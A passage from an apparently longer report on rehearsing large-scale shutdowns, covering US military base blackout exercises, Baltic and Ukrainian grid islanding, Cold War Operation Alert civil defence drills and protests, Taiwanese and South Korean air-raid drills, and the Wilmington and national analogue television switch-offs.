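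Real outages can last much longer than the typical exercise, which covers only the opening hours of the most serious ones. In one year, Army installations reported more than 1,100 utility outages, and outages of eight hours or more accounted for over 90% of the lost hours (Beehler and Surash, 2020, *Cutting the Cord to Test Energy Resilience*). In 2009, an ice storm left Fort Knox in Kentucky without power for ten days.

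A few organisations are trying to close this gap. The Texas Military Department's *Powering Through the Dark* (2026) claims a Defense Department record of 72 hours running on microgrids alone. A microgrid is a local network with its own generation that can run without the main grid. The claim comes from a press release, but three days is long enough to test fuel deliveries and staff shifts.

The law's definition of "energy" includes natural gas, steam and hot water, but accounts of the exercises describe cutting only the electricity. Some bases have generators that burn natural gas. If that gas is piped in from off the base, the base still depends on an outside supply, and a disaster that stopped the electricity could also stop the gas.

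### What the blackouts revealed

Robert McMahon, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for sustainment, told Congress in October 2019 that his office could hold any number of tabletops, but "when you actually pull the plug, the question is, what actually goes on". His office had held four exercises by then, and he said the main lesson was how much the results differed from what senior leaders, including those at his own level, had expected.

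MIT News describes several failures that Lincoln Laboratory's engineers saw. The last column below is a judgement about which cheaper check might have found each failure.

| What went wrong | Cause | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and computers went dead | The batteries that bridge the gap before a generator takes over had aged or run down | Test each battery under load |
| Parts of buildings stayed dark | Staff wrongly believed that the generator supplied the whole building | Disconnect one building |
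| Computer rooms overheated | The air conditioning was not on the generator's circuit | Disconnect one building for several hours |
| Fire-fighting foam filled a hangar | Pressure dropped at the moment a switch reset | Probably none |
| Parents had to arrange childcare while on duty | Official guidance restricts generators at some daycare centres | Ask about childcare in a tabletop |

Most of these failures could have been found without a base-wide blackout. The daycare problem was in written guidance, and a facilitator could have found it by asking what parents would do at noon. But nobody seems to have asked, or the answer had not reached the commanders. The foam problem was different because it took two simultaneous events, which an exercise planner probably would not have scripted.

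The second failure is more surprising because bases were already testing their generators. *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* (Gest, 2025), an article from the US Army Corps of Engineers, explains that some bases ran the engines for a few minutes each month without fully disconnecting the building. The lights therefore stayed on whether or not the generator was wired to them. The monthly test showed only that the engine could run, but people took it as proof that the building could run on the generator.

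Other faults involve dependencies between buildings. Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey regularly tested individual generators, but a base-wide outage of more than 12 hours in November 2020 revealed weaknesses that these tests had missed. A base official said in *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug* (Stapleton, 2020) that weaknesses running from one building to another do not show up when an outage is brief or confined to one area. For example, an office with a working generator can lose its phones because the network equipment is in another building that has no generator, and testing either building alone would miss this.

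Gest adds that at some bases, drinking water soon ran out or sewage began to overflow. Fuel pumps stopped, clinics had no backup power and shops threw food away. These problems affect people who have nothing to do with the equipment that failed, and a planner who talks only to electricians may never hear about them.

### How much the planning finds

The people who run the exercises also put a lot of value on the planning before the outage. Martha Kiene, who runs the Army engineers' team for these exercises, told Broughton that planning is 85% of an exercise. Christopher Lashway of Lincoln Laboratory calls planning a chance to fix problems before the power goes off, partly because it brings together people who depend on one another and may never have spoken.

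Fort Stewart and its airfield went further, each cutting one circuit every month for a year before the full outage, then meeting to discuss what had gone wrong and repairing faulty generators. By April 2026 they had presumably fixed many of the easier faults. The exercise would have gone worse without those repairs, so a good result shows that the preparation worked but reveals little about how an unprepared base would do.

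No published count separates the faults that planners found beforehand from those that the outage exposed, so nobody can say how much of the benefit an organisation could get by doing the site visits and then leaving the power on. It could probably get a large part of the benefit this way once. The approaching outage gives people a reason to check their answers, because a manager who says the generator covers the whole building will soon find out in front of the commander whether that is true. An organisation that kept cancelling the outage would lose that incentive. Recording the date each fault was found would take almost no effort and would help answer the question.

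The Department of Defense's *Black Start Exercises and Energy Resilience Tabletop Exercises* recommends tabletop exercises where a real outage is unfeasible. Walker Mills, a Marine officer, and Nicholas Judson of Lincoln Laboratory point out in the *Marine Corps Gazette* (2022) that a tabletop can play out over days or weeks but lacks a blackout's realism.

### Whether bases repaired what failed

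These exercises can help show whether people fix a fault more readily after experiencing it than after reading about it. Kiene says that several funded projects at Fort Hood came directly from the exercise there, and other bases have bought generators or reviewed whether a childcare centre should have backup power. MIT News credits the programme with prompting the law that now requires such exercises. This looks better than the record of the pandemic exercises, after which there was often nobody responsible for acting on the findings.

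The evidence comes mostly from the organisations that run the programme, though, and they do not publish how many recommended repairs each base has completed. Military bases also have advantages over a city council, including a headquarters that tracks the repairs and a large defence budget. The Army has chosen Fort Bragg and Fort Hood among five sites for small nuclear reactors, according to *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages* (Skinner, 2026). Both had held blackout exercises, but Skinner does not say that the exercises led to the choice.

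Fort Knox offers a more direct test. It built up its own generating capacity after the 2009 ice storm, and in October 2019 it disconnected all six of its substations and ran on generators for two hours. Less than a month later, circuits failed twice in the northeast of the post, and Beehler and Surash report that the backup system worked as designed. These failures were small, though, and the storm had prompted the investment long before any exercise.

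### Announced and unannounced blackouts

An unannounced outage is a better test because people cannot prepare by charging their phones, filling the fuel tanks or moving important work to another day. But it also puts unprepared people at more risk. Bases have tried several compromises.

Fort Hood announced the exact date of its outage more than two months ahead. Leaders chose the spring school holiday to avoid disrupting classes, and mid-March because nobody would need much heating or air conditioning. Military police directed traffic, the housing company provided lunch, and the childcare centres closed for three days. These choices reduced disruption but also made the test easier. In mild weather, for example, computer rooms may not overheat as they did in other exercises. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force demonstrates defense-wide leadership through energy resilience readiness exercises*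 (2022) sets out the opposite policy of holding outages at times of peak demand and telling only those who need to know the date.

Joint Base Lewis-McChord's *Energy Resilience Readiness Exercises (ERRE) and Black Start Exercise (BSE)*, a public guide from the Washington state base, describes a compromise between announced and surprise outages. The base held five smaller outages between January and June 2025, then told residents to expect a large one on an unspecified day in July. Housing would lose power for at least an hour and many other facilities for at least eight. The notice gave residents time to plan for refrigerated medicines, and because of it the housing office refused to pay for spoiled food.

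Fort McCoy in Wisconsin held an eight-hour power outage exercise without notice on 10 September 2024. Staff in buildings without generators went home to work. Little training was under way, which DVIDS says probably made the exercise easier. Staff could work from home because their houses still had electricity and internet access, but many would have lost both in a regional blackout.

Keeping an exercise secret can confuse the public, as happened at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, the Army's most populated post. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Bragg cut power for thousands to test ‘real-world reactions’*, the power went off at about ten at night on 24 April 2019. The post's first public notice, at five the next morning, gave no cause, and officials pretended that they were still trying to find out what had happened. They warned that driving was extremely hazardous and asked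 people to report suspicious activity. On social media, people speculated that it was a real cyberattack. The post announced at about eleven that morning that it was an exercise, and apologised later that day.

Accounts differ on whether the outage affected the hospital. Myers (2019), in *Fort Bragg apologizes for faux power outage*, says it did not, but the Star-Telegram quotes the hospital's announcement that it was working at reduced capability and rescheduling the morning's clinic appointments. Both could be true if the building kept its power but the systems or staff it relied on lost theirs. The outage also affected refrigerated medicines in homes and in the post's pharmacies, and the Army invited residents to claim for their losses (Myers (2019), in *You can claim damages if the Fort Bragg power outage ruined your stuff*). Some residents supported the exercise, and one wrote that a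 spoiled gallon of milk was a small price to pay.

Sharon Burke, a former Pentagon official, told Cusick (*DoD's new climate drill*, 2022) that some base-wide exercises, including Fort Bragg's, had surprised base commanders. Surprising commanders is useful because it tests whether anyone can take charge during a power outage.

Pretending not to know the cause is harder to defend. Withholding the date makes residents' reactions more realistic, but the pretence continued after the power had gone off, when people were deciding whether to drive or wondering whether they were under attack. It could also make them doubt the next official message, which might be about a real emergency. With the Lewis-McChord approach, a base keeps most of the surprise without lying to anyone, and it can also announce immediately that the outage is an exercise. The base would then learn less about how people behave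 when they suspect an attack, but a simulated exercise can cover that.

### Running a country's grid alone

As a rehearsal, some countries have disconnected their national grid from the larger one that kept it stable, but none has switched off all its electricity.

The generators in a connected grid turn in step, and in Europe the grid runs at a frequency of 50 cycles a second. When a large power station fails, the frequency begins to fall, and generators across the whole grid put out more power to stop the fall. A small country with a separate grid has fewer generators to make up the loss, so the frequency falls faster and operators have less time to respond. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and this causes a blackout.

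A grid operator cannot learn much from a partial disconnection about whether the country can keep its grid frequency stable alone. Neighbouring grids can go on steadying the frequency through a single synchronous line, so the operator has to disconnect every such line.

The grids of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been part of the Russian-controlled system since Soviet times. Lithuania ran its grid alone for about ten hours as a test in April 2023. On 8 February 2025 all three countries disconnected from Russia and Belarus, ran their joint grid alone for about a day while engineers tested its stability, and joined the continental European grid through Poland on 9 February. Customers kept their power throughout. The three countries had to control frequency themselves, but they still had some outside supply through undersea cables to Finland and Sweden, which can carry electricity between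 grids that do not run in step.

To join the continental European grid, Ukraine had to show that its own grid could run without Russia. Its operators disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian systems in the early hours of 24 February 2022 for a test that was meant to last three days. Russia invaded a few hours later, and Ukraine never reconnected to those systems. Its grid, together with Moldova's, ran alone for three weeks until European operators connected both countries on 16 March, about a year earlier than planned.

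The operators had only a few hours of rehearsal before the emergency began, and years of preparation for joining the European grid probably helped much more. Demand also fell as people fled and factories closed, which left spare generating capacity but made it harder to match supply to demand.

### Why people accepted these shutdowns

These exercises were acceptable because the organisers could reconnect the supply, had set an end point, and had a strong reason to take the risk. A base's power lines stay intact during an exercise, so a commander can restore the supply if something goes badly wrong. Private utilities have often volunteered to disconnect and reconnect bases in the middle of the night. The reasons for the exercises are also easy to explain. A base that fails in a blackout may be unable to send its troops, and the Baltic states and Ukraine wanted to end their dependence on Russia.

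Military bases also have the advantage that commanders can order soldiers to direct traffic, hand out ration packs and excuse parents from duty, and residents are used to exercises. MIT News acknowledges that blackouts on this scale might not be feasible for the public. Even an exercise on a base can affect people who never agreed to take part. In one Georgia exercise, the planners had to work with a city whose residents partly relied on the base's power plant.

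A blackout exercise is also easier than many shutdowns would be, because organisers can cut the power with a few switches at known places and safely turn it back on. An organisation that has shut down a technology because it is causing harm cannot end the disruption by turning it back on. However, Ukraine lost the option to reconnect within hours of disconnecting, for reasons outside its operators' control, so an organiser who plans an eight-hour outage should have fuel, staff and supplies for several days.

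## Cold War civil defence drills that needed the public to take part

From 1955 to 1961, the United States held Operation Alert, an annual rehearsal for a Soviet nuclear attack. The drill was meant to get people under cover and involved no technology shutdown, but it stopped traffic and business in many cities at once for a few minutes on official orders. The government had to persuade or compel millions of civilians, rather than soldiers under command, to interrupt their day for a simulated attack. The drill ended after growing numbers of people refused to obey it, so it offers useful evidence on when the public will put up with a rehearsal.

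### The imaginary attack of 15 June 1955

The Federal Civil Defense Administration ran Operation Alert, beginning with a "dress rehearsal" in 1954 that did not require the public to take part (Willever 2020, *Protesting “For Conscience’ Sake”*). In 1955, New York State made failure to take cover punishable by a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail (penalties from PBS's *Operation Alert*).

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Civil Defense, 1955* uses newspaper reports to follow that year's drill almost hour by hour. In the script, nuclear bombs fell on 55 cities in the continental United States and six in its territories. The first hit New Bedford, Massachusetts, at 1:22 p.m., and Boston and Providence were hit two minutes later. A simulated five-megaton bomb hit New York, where sirens sent most people indoors for what should have been ten minutes. Thirteen of the cities were not told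 in advance that they would be targets.

President Eisenhower left the White House by car just after noon. On the road he signed a proclamation of civil defence emergency, and his staff radioed the news to the head of civil defence. He then spoke to the nation from a secret relocation centre. That night officials announced an imaginary toll of five million dead, almost five million injured and ten million homeless. *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), a press report from just before the drill, says that the president, the cabinet and other officials would spend three days working on the problems they expected in the first month of a nuclear war.

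The exercise therefore mixed real actions with invented ones:

| Part of the exercise | What happened | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Bombs hit 61 cities in the script | Simulated |
| Taking cover | People went indoors when the sirens sounded | Real, where people complied |
| Evacuation | Denver moved about 2,400 people to the mountains, and Houston emptied 275 downtown blocks | Real, in some cities |
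| Government's move | About 15,000 government workers left Washington | Real |
| Casualties | Officials estimated the dead, injured and homeless | Simulated |
| Recovery | Officials at relocation sites dealt with the aftermath | Simulated |

Even the government's move was only partly real. Key staff went to relocation centres, but other employees only had to leave their offices and gather at assigned vehicles before a simulated evacuation (CIA, 1955). One CIA office announced the exercise to its staff three weeks ahead. Under the intelligence agencies' plan, the CIA's *IAC Plan for Operation Alert 1955* (1955), staff were to assume for day-to-day work that no attack had taken place and Washington was intact. Intelligence staff could therefore test whether they could work from a new site, but they did not rehearse the loss of the old one.

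### What officials could learn from ten minutes

The drill let officials see whether people obeyed a siren, and compliance varied widely. Most New Yorkers went indoors and Wall Street suspended trading, but 17,000 people at Yankee Stadium stayed in their seats while the baseball game paused for 23 minutes. In Philadelphia, which had no warning that it would be a target, most motorists kept driving and most pedestrians kept walking. Civil defence officials in Peoria, Illinois, refused to take part because their director preferred to leave his volunteers at their ordinary jobs.

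Officials had no agreed way of scoring these results. In Los Angeles, government workers headed for shelters but everyone else ignored the sirens. A report on the city's exercise mentioned confusion, some panic and traffic problems, yet concluded that "basically, the population responded well". That conclusion would have been much harder to reach if officials had set a target beforehand, such as clearing a named set of streets within three minutes. Three minutes would have been reasonable, because New York's streets cleared in less than two in another year's drill, according to CBS News' *Almanac*. Philadelphia's poor result might also reflect the lack of notice, but one city is not enough evidence to tell.

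The drill also revealed unscripted faults in signals and communications. In New York the all-clear sounded four minutes early and sent people back into the streets, an error in the restart that a tabletop exercise could not have produced. More than 100 reporters gathered at an emergency press centre to spread official news, but they read about the attacks on a board of news agency reports hours before the official news arrived. The television networks had an hour's notice of the president's speech, and only two carried it live.

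Washington's sirens sounded soon after the president left, about three hours before the city's bomb was due, but the drill's scriptwriters had chosen that interval. The drill could therefore show how people responded to a warning, but not how much warning they would get in a real attack. Warning time mattered a great deal for evacuation. A committee advising New York's mayor had estimated in March 1955 that, with one hour's warning, about three million people might have no way to escape the target area except on foot.

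Most importantly, the drill could not show whether taking cover would save anyone. That depended on the size of the bomb, the fallout and the buildings, and sheltering in a doorway for ten minutes tested none of these. The drill also did not rehearse evacuation, the government's preferred response. Three months earlier Val Peterson, the head of civil defence, had told senators that evacuation was the only practical solution.

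Some places went on to hold real evacuation tests. During Operation Alert, Portland's mayor heard that the lives of more than 70,000 citizens had hypothetically been saved, and the city held its own evacuation test in September 1955. The City of Portland's *Report on Operation Green Light* (1955) assesses that test. In December 1958 about 500 families from Solano County, California, travelled to the city of Chico and stayed overnight with private families, so organisers could check the route, registration desks, meals and beds. These tests involved far fewer people than a national siren drill, but they could reveal faults in the plans people would have used in an emergency.

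### The people who stayed outside

Small pacifist groups saw the new penalties as an opportunity to protest. On 15 June 1955 they sat down in City Hall Park in Manhattan when the sirens sounded. Counts of the arrests range from 27 to 29, and the highest probably includes Rocco Parilli, a shoe shiner who seems to have been sitting nearby by chance. In *How We Defeated Compulsory Air Raid Drills in New York City*, Hennacy describes the hearing from the protesters' side. He recalls the judge blaming them for the drill's simulated deaths, telling them that three million people had theoretically died in the raid "and you are the murderers".

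Protesters argued that taking cover was useless against a hydrogen bomb and that the drills misled people into thinking they could survive a nuclear war. In the first few years, very few were willing to go to jail over it. Hennacy counts 19 refusers in 1956, ten in 1957 and nine in 1958. Dorothy Day, the editor of the *Catholic Worker*, was arrested for the fifth and last time in 1959, according to Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* (2009).

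In 1960 a group of young mothers changed the protest. They asked people to come in their best clothes, bring their children and support a single belief: that peace was the only defence against nuclear war. About 1,000 people gathered in City Hall Park on 3 May. According to Willever, about 500 stayed there during the shelter period. Police arrested 26, and Hennacy says they deliberately passed over the older leaders and repeat offenders. Everyone who stayed still risked a year in jail, but officers could not arrest several hundred respectable-looking parents in a quarter of an hour, and probably did not want to be photographed trying to.

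The following year the crowd reached 2,000 to 2,500, and people also protested in New Jersey, Connecticut, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, Illinois and Minnesota. Doubts about the drills extended well beyond the protesters. In a survey of high school students in Schenectady, New York, quoted by Grems-Doolittle Library (2015), most respondents thought an attack would kill everyone in the area. One student said sitting at desks wouldn't help.

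### How punishment spread the protest

Six students at Drew University, a small college in New Jersey, stood outside during the 1960 drill. One of them, Robert Goff, later told Willever that he had wondered whether anyone had noticed. The campus civil defence officials had noticed and filed a complaint, and the police booked the students nine days after the drill.

The students' lawyer, Esther Frankel, argued that New Jersey's civil defence law dealt with threats and emergencies and did not cover a test. The local judge replied that if she was right, "we've been working many years for nothing". He found the students guilty and fined one of them $50 and three others $10 each, plus costs. The question matters for any compulsory rehearsal because a government may have much narrower powers when practising for an emergency than during one.

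The case also turned public opinion in the town towards the students. The local newspaper attacked them, then printed more than a dozen letters in reply, none of which criticised the protest. Donors covered the legal fee. In 1961 about 70 students attended a rally before the drill, and seven new protesters stayed outside during it. The judge fined those seven too, and two appealed.

New Jersey's appeal court rejected every argument in October 1962. The judges held that the state could protect people who did not wish to be protected, and that a drill was "much more than an enforced ritual". The US Supreme Court had already declined to hear the case of New York's 1955 protesters, with only one justice voting to take it. The government had won in court, but the drills had ended by then.

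### Why the drills stopped

The government cancelled Operation Alert in 1962, and Hennacy thought the protesters had won. According to CONELRAD (2010), a blog on Cold War history, the New York police had asked for the cancellation. This would fit the difficulty of arresting such large crowds, but other accounts do not confirm the request.

The protests probably made the drill too embarrassing to repeat in New York, but they are a weaker explanation for the rest of the country, where fewer people protested and many had ignored the sirens. Federal policy was also changing. In 1961 President Kennedy moved most civil defence work to the Defense Department and put more money into fallout shelters. Long-range missiles were cutting the possible warning from hours to minutes, which made a slow departure from Washington look unrealistic.

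### Rehearsal or theatre

Historians disagree about what the drills were for. In *The Imaginary War* (1994), Guy Oakes argued that officials used them to manage the public's feelings. In his account, officials feared that terror of the bomb would weaken support for nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing war by threatening to retaliate, so they tried to replace terror with a milder fear that people could control by following instructions. His evidence is mainly the planners' own studies and publicity, which are good sources on what officials intended but cannot show whether anybody felt calmer.

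The theatre historian Tracy Davis took the drills more seriously as practice. Her *Stages of Emergency* (2007) compares American, Canadian and British exercises and treats them as theatrical rehearsals, in which people act out their parts to discover what goes wrong. She worked from exercise scripts, plans and reports. Those records cover the officials, who had parts to learn, much better than they cover pedestrians sheltering in doorways.

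Dee Garrison's *Bracing for Armageddon* (2006) calls Operation Alert a "giant annual sociodrama". In her account, the government wanted to show that it could master a nuclear crisis, but the drills gave its critics a yearly occasion to protest and a cause that thousands of people could support for a day. She relied heavily on the peace movement's records. Willever points out that such sources favour experienced activists in large organisations. They include fewer of the people who quietly ignored the siren, as many Drew students did in their classrooms and a dormitory.

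Davis's account fits the officials' part of the exercise better. The intelligence agencies planned to test, among other things, whether they could do essential wartime work from relocation sites, and officials who only wanted a show would have had little reason to leave 13 cities unwarned. Oakes's account fits the public's part better. People in the street had no task beyond getting indoors, and newspapers gave them a simulated death toll the next day. Similarly, a deputy director of civil defence in Washington called the evacuation "not a drill but a show" at the time, refused to take part and lost his job.

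### Britain left the public out

Britain avoided compulsory national drills of this kind. Its Civil Defence Corps (1949–1968) trained volunteers in rescue, first aid and welfare, and officials rehearsed emergency government among themselves. Because these exercises did not involve the wider public, nobody could be prosecuted for ignoring them, but planners learned little about how the public would behave.

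Keeping much of the planning secret also caused trouble. In 1963 a group of activists called Spies for Peace broke into an underground headquarters for regional government near Reading and published a pamphlet revealing its location and purpose. Many people learned from the pamphlet that the government had prepared shelters for officials. Americans, by contrast, already knew that their president had a shelter because he had broadcast from it.

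### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea still hold drills that interrupt daily life, and both face a military threat that their citizens can easily picture. Taiwan's annual air-raid drill, Wan'an, dates from 1978. For 30 minutes, drivers must pull over and pedestrians must leave the street, and anyone who refuses risks a fine of NT$30,000 to NT$150,000 (roughly US$1,000 to US$5,000). Trains keep running to limit the disruption.

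In July 2025 the government merged Wan'an with a disaster-response exercise to form the Urban Resilience Exercise. The drill moved across the island region by region over four days, overlapping with the armed forces' main annual exercise. Local authorities also practised treating mass casualties and handing out supplies. These changes give more people something to practise other than standing still, which addresses the weakness that made the American drill look pointless.

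South Korea held a nationwide public drill on 23 August 2023, its first in six years. Sirens sounded at 2 p.m., people had to stay in shelters or underground for 15 minutes, and drivers on about 200 stretches of road had to stop for five minutes. About 580,000 people from some 4,000 public bodies and other organisations took part in the wider government exercise that week. Participation on the street was uneven. Counting pedestrians at a sample of junctions before and after the siren would measure public turnout far better than counting the officials on duty.

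If all 51 million South Koreans had stopped for 15 minutes, the drill would have taken almost 13 million hours. Stopping all eight million New Yorkers for ten minutes in 1955 would have taken about 1.3 million hours. The real losses were much smaller because most people were already indoors and could carry on working. Still, the potential loss of working time is large, so governments keep such drills short.

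### Keeping the public's consent

People are more likely to accept a drill if what they have to do could plausibly help. Most New Yorkers went indoors during the 1955 drill, but the protests grew around the argument that taking cover was useless against a hydrogen bomb. Shutdown rehearsals have an advantage because people can check for themselves whether the fallback works. A passenger who pays by paper voucher for a day knows by evening whether the vouchers worked. If they didn't, the organisers need to say so and fix the problem before asking people to take part again.

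People also need to be able to take part in a drill without endorsing the policy behind it. Many Americans who might have practised for a fire or a flood saw taking cover as an endorsement of nuclear weapons. A government rehearsing the shutdown of a disputed technology would face the same suspicion, both from people who oppose the shutdown and from people who think the technology should never have been switched on. It could reduce this suspicion by publishing what the exercise is meant to test and then the results, including the embarrassing ones.

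Penalising people who refuse to take part in drills works less well than getting their agreement. Penalties deterred most people from open protest for five years, but the Drew prosecutions started a month of argument over a gesture that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and New York's law became unenforceable once a few hundred people ignored it together. Organisers would learn more by counting the people who refuse and asking them why than by fining them. Enforcement is easier to defend when one person's refusal endangers others, such as when a driver blocks an ambulance route.

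Finally, officials should share the inconvenience of a drill. Eisenhower drove to a secret refuge while others stood in doorways, and Congress carried on as usual. In a shutdown drill, officials can set a better example by losing the service when everyone else does. They should also tell the public immediately that it is a drill, which Fort Bragg's officials failed to do, and exempt people whom the interruption could hurt.

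## Switching off one region at a time

Organisers who want to see how the public copes with a real shutdown can limit it in three ways. They can switch off one region permanently before the rest of the country, switch off each region in turn so that the early regions serve as rehearsals for the later ones, or switch off everywhere for a few minutes. Broadcasters used all three when they ended analogue television.

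Digital signals need less room on the airwaves than analogue ones, so many governments decided to replace analogue television broadcasts with digital ones. After the switch, an older television with an aerial went blank unless its owner had connected a converter box. Households with cable or satellite usually did not need to do anything. The shutdown was permanent, so the converter box was the fallback and nobody had to rehearse a restart.

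### Wilmington goes first

The United States planned to end analogue broadcasting by its main stations on 17 February 2009. Michael Copps, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, suggested testing the switch-off in one place first. At noon on 8 September 2008, five commercial stations in Wilmington, North Carolina, replaced their analogue programmes with an on-screen message that told viewers where to call for help.

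Saffo (2008), the city's mayor, told a Senate committee that the FCC prepared for the day by assigning a staff member to each of the five counties involved. These staff answered questions at festivals, churches, farmers' markets and centres for older people. The FCC also promised to postpone the switch if a hurricane was approaching.

According to TV Technology's *Wilmington Lesson*, the stations left their analogue signals on for 30 days so they could easily restore the old service in an emergency. An engineer had warned in TV Technology's *FCC Shutting Off Analog TV Early in Wilmington, N.C* that an old transmitter may not restart properly after a long time off.

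### What viewers called about

The FCC's helpline took 797 calls on the day of the switch and 1,828 in the first week. The FCC's *Wilmington, NC DTV Transition* sorts them by reason:

| Reason for calling | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Could not receive WECT, the NBC station | 581 | 154 |
| Other reception problems | 407 | 142 |
| Trouble with a converter box | 301 | 40 |
| No coupon or no box | 185 | 54 |
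| Knew about the switch but had not prepared | 163 | 23 |
| Did not know about the switch, its date or which stations it covered | 91 | 9 |
| Other | 100 | 22 |
| Total | 1,828 | 444 |

Only 5% of the first week's callers had not known about the shutdown beforehand, so the publicity had worked. Equipment caused far more trouble. WECT had moved its transmitter closer to Wilmington, which improved its signal in the city but cut off viewers farther away. Many of them lived outside the Wilmington area, some as far away as Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, according to TV Technology's *Wilmington Transition Prompts 1,200 FCC Calls*. Preparing earlier would not have solved their problem.

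A simpler problem was that many viewers did not know they had to make their converter boxes scan for channels, and scan again after the switch. TV Technology's *One percent of Wilmington households sought help following transition* reports that FCC staff resolved 80% of the box problems, often by telling the caller to rescan. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this problem, because the officials would have assumed that a viewer with a box was ready.

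Saffo says that the first callers were mostly older people who had struggled with the box or not wanted to try it. Later callers came from the general public. A few households could not afford a box even with the government's $40 coupon, and FCC grant rules did not let the city spend the money on them. The local Walmart sold out of boxes three days before the switch, according to HDTV Magazine's *Wilmington NC*.

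The city also ran its own helpline, which received more than 300 calls in the first week and had one person to answer them. About 80% of the callers needed only advice over the phone. Firefighters visited the rest and checked their smoke alarms. Residents who might have turned away a stranger were willing to let a firefighter in.

Calls also surged at three in the afternoon, when Oprah Winfrey's talk show began. The stations had switched three hours earlier, but many people evidently noticed only when they wanted to watch something. Organisers who close their help desk an hour after a shutdown could miss most of the people affected.

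### What officials changed

Until Wilmington, the national campaign had concentrated on the date and the coupons. Afterwards, officials told viewers to apply for a coupon, buy a box and try it before the switch. Copps sent the FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, nine suggestions, including more field tests, a larger call centre and advice on aerials and rescanning (TV Technology's *Post-Wilmington* lists all nine). The FCC then focused on cities where more than 15% of people relied on aerials (Connecticut Public, 2008).

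The help desk changed most. By February 2009 the FCC had trained its agents to talk callers through a rescan. By June a recording gave the rescan instructions at the start of every call. The FCC also added languages beyond English and Spanish, and let callers transfer between its own helpline and the coupon line.

### Whether Wilmington was a fair sample

Martin told Congress that the calls came to 1% of Wilmington's households. But about 93% of households there had cable or satellite, and the first week's calls came to 13% of the roughly 14,000 that relied on an aerial. Lung made the same objection in *FCC Chairman Updates Congress on Wilmington Analog Shutdown*. The 13% figure is too high, though, because some callers lived outside the area and others wanted help with a second set. Leaving out the calls about WECT lowers it to about 9%, which is probably more accurate.

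Other differences are harder to correct with arithmetic. According to Next TV's *Wilmington Pulls Plug on Analog*, the stations volunteered, and Martin doubted that the FCC could force any station to switch early. All of them had already built their digital equipment and were running it at full power. A station that was behind on construction would have been more likely to run into trouble but less likely to volunteer. A public station, WUNJ, stayed on analogue to carry emergency information, so an unprepared household could still watch one channel.

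Wilmington also had far more help than other places could expect. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, warned in *Wilmington DTV Pilot an Opportunity to Better Prepare Nation's Most Vulnerable* that the money and staff would "not be replicated in every vulnerable community". A large city would struggle to send firefighters to every home that asked.

All these differences made the switch look easier than it would be elsewhere. WECT's new transmitter added hundreds of calls, but they reflected a national problem rather than a local one. Martin told Congress that about 15% of stations would reach fewer viewers with their digital signals (TV Technology's *Congress reviews Wilmington test before industry conversion*).

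### The national switch-off

The country did not switch on the planned date. In January 2009 the coupon programme reached its spending limit and began putting applicants on a waiting list, and Congress moved the deadline to 12 June. The Wilmington test could not have revealed this problem, because one small city's requests were too few to exhaust a national fund. An official from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, had spotted the weakness without a live test, and told Congress in September 2008 that the agency issuing the coupons had no plan for a late surge in demand.

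Stations could still switch early, and 421 did so in February, when the helpline took 28,315 calls in a day. Another 971 switched on 12 June. The helpline received about 317,000 calls that day and more than 900,000 over roughly a week, according to TV Technology's *Call Count Exceeds 900,000*. The next table compares the Wilmington and national switches, using the FCC's counts and totals of about 180,000 television households in the Wilmington area and 112.8 million in the country.

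| | Wilmington, September 2008 | Nationwide, June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the first two days, as a share of television households | 0.68% | 0.41% |
| Fall in calls from the first day to the second | 47% | 54% |
| Callers who could not receive one particular station | 32% | 26% |
| Callers with wider reception problems | 22% | 23% |
| Callers who needed help with a converter box | 16% | 28% |

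The comparison is rough because the last three rows cover the whole first week for Wilmington but, for the country, only the people who spoke to an FCC agent on the Sunday after the switch. Still, the main reasons for calling had already appeared in Wilmington, and calls there tailed off at a similar rate, which is useful for deciding how long to keep extra staff.

Wilmington was a worse guide to the number of calls. The Los Angeles Times' *Digital TV test shows the FCC will need more phones* scaled up Wilmington's first-day calls to about 564,000 nationwide, and suggested the real figure could be much higher because 12% of Americans relied on aerials, compared with 8% in Wilmington. The true figure was a little over half the estimate. Many stations had switched before the national shutdown, which spread the calls over several months, and viewers had had nine more months of publicity and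 a better help desk. The trial may therefore have helped reduce the number of calls.

About a third of the calls on 12 June were about coupons. In *700,000 callers phone digital TV hot line*, Nakashima (2009) took this as a sign that at least 100,000 people still lacked the right equipment.

### Soft tests: everywhere for a few minutes

In a soft test, a station interrupts its analogue signal for a few minutes and shows a message saying that anyone who can read it is not ready. The digital signal continues as normal, so each household tests its own equipment and only those that fail see the message. Wilmington's stations held two of these tests before the switch, one lasting a minute and the other five.

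On 21 May 2009, stations in 125 of the country's 210 television markets held a national soft test. Most interrupted their programmes in the morning, at noon and in the evening, so the test reached people who watched at different times of day, according to Benton Institute's *Early Soft-Test Returns*. The helpline took 55,000 calls, compared with about 15,000 on a normal day, according to TV Technology's *FCC Gets 55,000 Calls from DTV Soft Test*. Copps, by then the FCC's acting chairman, said that the test "did exactly what it was supposed to do".

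It prompted only a small share of the people who needed to act. The ratings company Nielsen estimated that 2.9% of television households, about 3.3 million homes, were still unready that month. Even if all 40,000 extra calls came from unready homes, only about 1% of those homes called. Others may have made their own arrangements, missed the message or lived where no station took part.

The test may also have come too late. About half of the early callers asked about coupons, either to apply for one or to track one they had requested. In 2008 the agency issuing the coupons had advised people to allow four weeks between ordering one and having a working box. If that was still true, anyone who ordered on the day of the test would not have been ready by 12 June, 22 days later. Organisers should hold a soft test early enough to fix the problems it reveals before the shutdown.

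A few minutes of text also cannot show whether a converter box will find every channel after the switch or whether a station's new signal will reach the house, so a household that passes a soft test can still lose a channel on the day.

### Britain's regions in turn

Britain switched to digital television region by region between 2007 and 2012, beginning with about 25,000 households around Whitehaven, in the Copeland district of north-west England. The organisers started there because the local transmitter covered a clearly defined area, according to TechRadar's *Digital switchover is go!*. Advanced Television's *Bumpy start for digital TV switchover* (2007) reported that up to 20% of households there still had not bought a box on the eve of the switch.

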